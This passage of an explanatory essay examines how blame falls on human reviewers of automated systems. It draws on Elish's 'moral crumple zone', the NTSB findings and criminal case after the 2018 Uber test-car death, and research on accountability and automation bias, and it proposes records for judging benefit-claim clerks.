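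Elish objects that the rules often leave nobody but these operators to blame, though she doesn't claim they made no mistakes. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure. A benefits office could create the same problem by signing a contract that calls every output "only a recommendation", because the provider could then say that its system has never made a wrong decision.

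Elish's idea of the crumple zone concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. Her few cases also can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. She gives one counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public only after long inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. Wrongful refusals usually come to light slowly and without headlines, so a clerk who approved one may be more likely to face blame from a manager with a log of approvals than from the press.

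### The Uber test car

Elish's article opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. The death later led to a full investigation and a criminal case.

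The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez had much more than brief training. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included practice with motorised dummies posing as pedestrians, a written test, a driving test and time on public roads with a mentor. She had since completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

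Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and stopped using her earlier positions each time the label changed. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second in such situations, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if doing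 so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

Uber had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking, fearing that it would interfere with the self-driving system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

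The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

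About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Yet Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones in the previous year. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

These findings don't settle who deserved blame. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law prohibits using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

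#### The criminal case

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

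Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. The operator, rather than the company, was convicted of a crime.

Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. She deserved blame because she could have braked and she broke a rule against phone use that Uber had taught her. Uber also deserved blame because it had removed the colleague who might have stopped her and had hardly looked at the video that would have caught her. Only Vasquez faced charges, but this alone doesn't prove that the prosecutors were wrong, since criminal law has its own tests for when a company is guilty.

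#### How reviewing a decision is different

Vasquez had to notice a hazard that could appear at any moment and react within seconds. The law journal article raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to do that. By contrast, the clerk's case stays on screen until the clerk decides, and the payslip remains in the file to check.

The clerk therefore has more control than Vasquez had, but may have less knowledge. Anyone watching the road would know to brake for a woman pushing a bicycle, whereas a clerk can read a payslip carefully and not realise that anything is wrong. A driver also finds out about a near miss immediately, while the clerk may never hear about a wrongful refusal.

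A clerk who approves claims unread while watching television has failed in much the same way as Vasquez, but one who reads every claim without knowing the rule is more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who looked at their instruments and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Whom do people blame?

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame between human and machine drivers. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

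When a reviewer approves a wrong decision, both the AI and the reviewer have made a mistake. If people judge benefit decisions as they judge car crashes, they will tend to be too easy on the AI system and the companies behind it. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the evidence comes from study participants who read short stories about deaths on the road.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied a case closer to reviewing in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. But they weren't reliably more lenient when the AI had also missed it than when there was no AI.

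A reviewer has a reason to agree with the AI, because wrongly overruling it looks worse than wrongly agreeing with it. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

### Does having to answer for decisions make people check?

There is a good argument for holding reviewers personally accountable. Some clerks will approve claims without reading them if they face no consequences for it, so taking all the blame off reviewers might make automation bias worse.

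The best-known evidence for this argument is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid, as in Skitka's earlier experiment. The researchers made some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower goals such as responding quickly. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

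These students could check whether the aid was right by looking at the accurate gauges in front of them. Accountability can't have the same effect on a clerk who doesn't know the holiday pay rule. That clerk might respond by rejecting more recommendations of every kind, or by approving them all because agreement is easier to defend.

It also matters what people have to answer for. Robodebt's staff were accountable too, but for the number of notices they processed.

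The evidence is weaker for professionals. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, participants who read that they were legally responsible for a hiring decision didn't check reliably more than the control group either.

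Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps explain the mixed results. People tend to think harder when they know before deciding that they will have to explain how they decided to a well-informed person whose view they don't know. When they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to say it. A benefits office could apply this by having a senior officer pick a few claims at random each week and ask the clerk to talk through them, including some the clerk was right to approve. This would probably do more good than an on-screen notice that the clerk is legally responsible.

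Harsh penalties can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of colleagues, but its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving. Nobody reported Vasquez, and once she was driving alone, no colleague was in the car to do so.

### Dividing responsibility

A fair division of blame depends on who could have known about an error and acted on it, and that can change over time. In the holiday pay example, the provider can test its system on payslips with one-off payments before selling it. If it doesn't, or if it finds the fault and leaves it out of the instructions, it deserves most of the blame for the first wrongful refusals.

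After several claimants have won appeals over holiday pay, the office has enough information to spot the pattern. If it keeps using the system and doesn't tell its clerks, the later refusals are largely the office's fault, even though a clerk's name is on each one. Once the office has explained the problem and given clerks time to look for it, a clerk who approves these refusals without opening the payslip deserves blame as well. The provider ought to fix the system in either case.

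The office remains responsible for how many claims each clerk reviews, what the targets reward, and what happens to clerks who disagree with the system, because only the office can change these things. The law also makes deployers responsible for reviewers' competence. A contract can determine whether the provider has to reimburse the office, but a careless provider is still to blame. Claimants shouldn't have to work out which organisation was at fault before they get their money.

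The EDPS warns against using oversight as a fallback when a system fails. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures didn't help, as well as why the controller didn't act. It also warns that organisations may put off testing a system properly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. It says this happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended some unsafe cancer treatments. The providers assumed that doctors would notice the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

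One objection is that if everyone blames "the system", nobody has to answer for anything. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands and used the Therac-25 as an example because many programmers and executives were involved. An office can reduce the problem by naming people other than the clerk. One manager could sign for the caseload and the briefing, and another for the decision to keep using the system after each batch of appeals.

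### Records that show whether the reviewer could judge

A log that contains only a name, a time and the word "approved" shows who had the task, but an investigator would need to know much more to judge whether that person deserves blame.

| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Did the clerk know about this kind of error? | Dated training material, and the clerk's answers on practice claims of that kind |
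| Was the evidence available? | The screen and documents as the clerk saw them, and the version of the AI system |
| Did the clerk look at the evidence? | Which documents the clerk opened, and a short reason in the clerk's own words |
| Was there enough time? | The number of claims that day, the targets and the clerk's other duties |
| Could the clerk safely disagree? | Managers' instructions, and what happened after earlier overrides |
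| Could clerks with this training catch such errors? | The group's catch rate on seeded errors of the same kind |

The EDPS recommends that outside auditors examine several of these matters, including whether reviewers have enough time and information and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge the system. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Claimants could then see whether the office had reason to expect its clerks to catch the kind of mistake made in their case.

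None of these records is conclusive. A payslip may be open for a minute while the clerk answers the phone, and clerks who have to give reasons for every approval will soon paste in the same sentence each time.

Detailed records can also make it easier to blame the reviewer. The camera in Vasquez's car repeatedly recorded her looking away, but Uber rarely watched the videos, so the recordings did nothing to prevent the crash. After Herzberg's death, investigators could see from the footage exactly when Vasquez had looked down. If the benefits office reads its records only after a complaint, it will learn a lot about what the clerk did on one day, but too late to change the briefing or the caseload.
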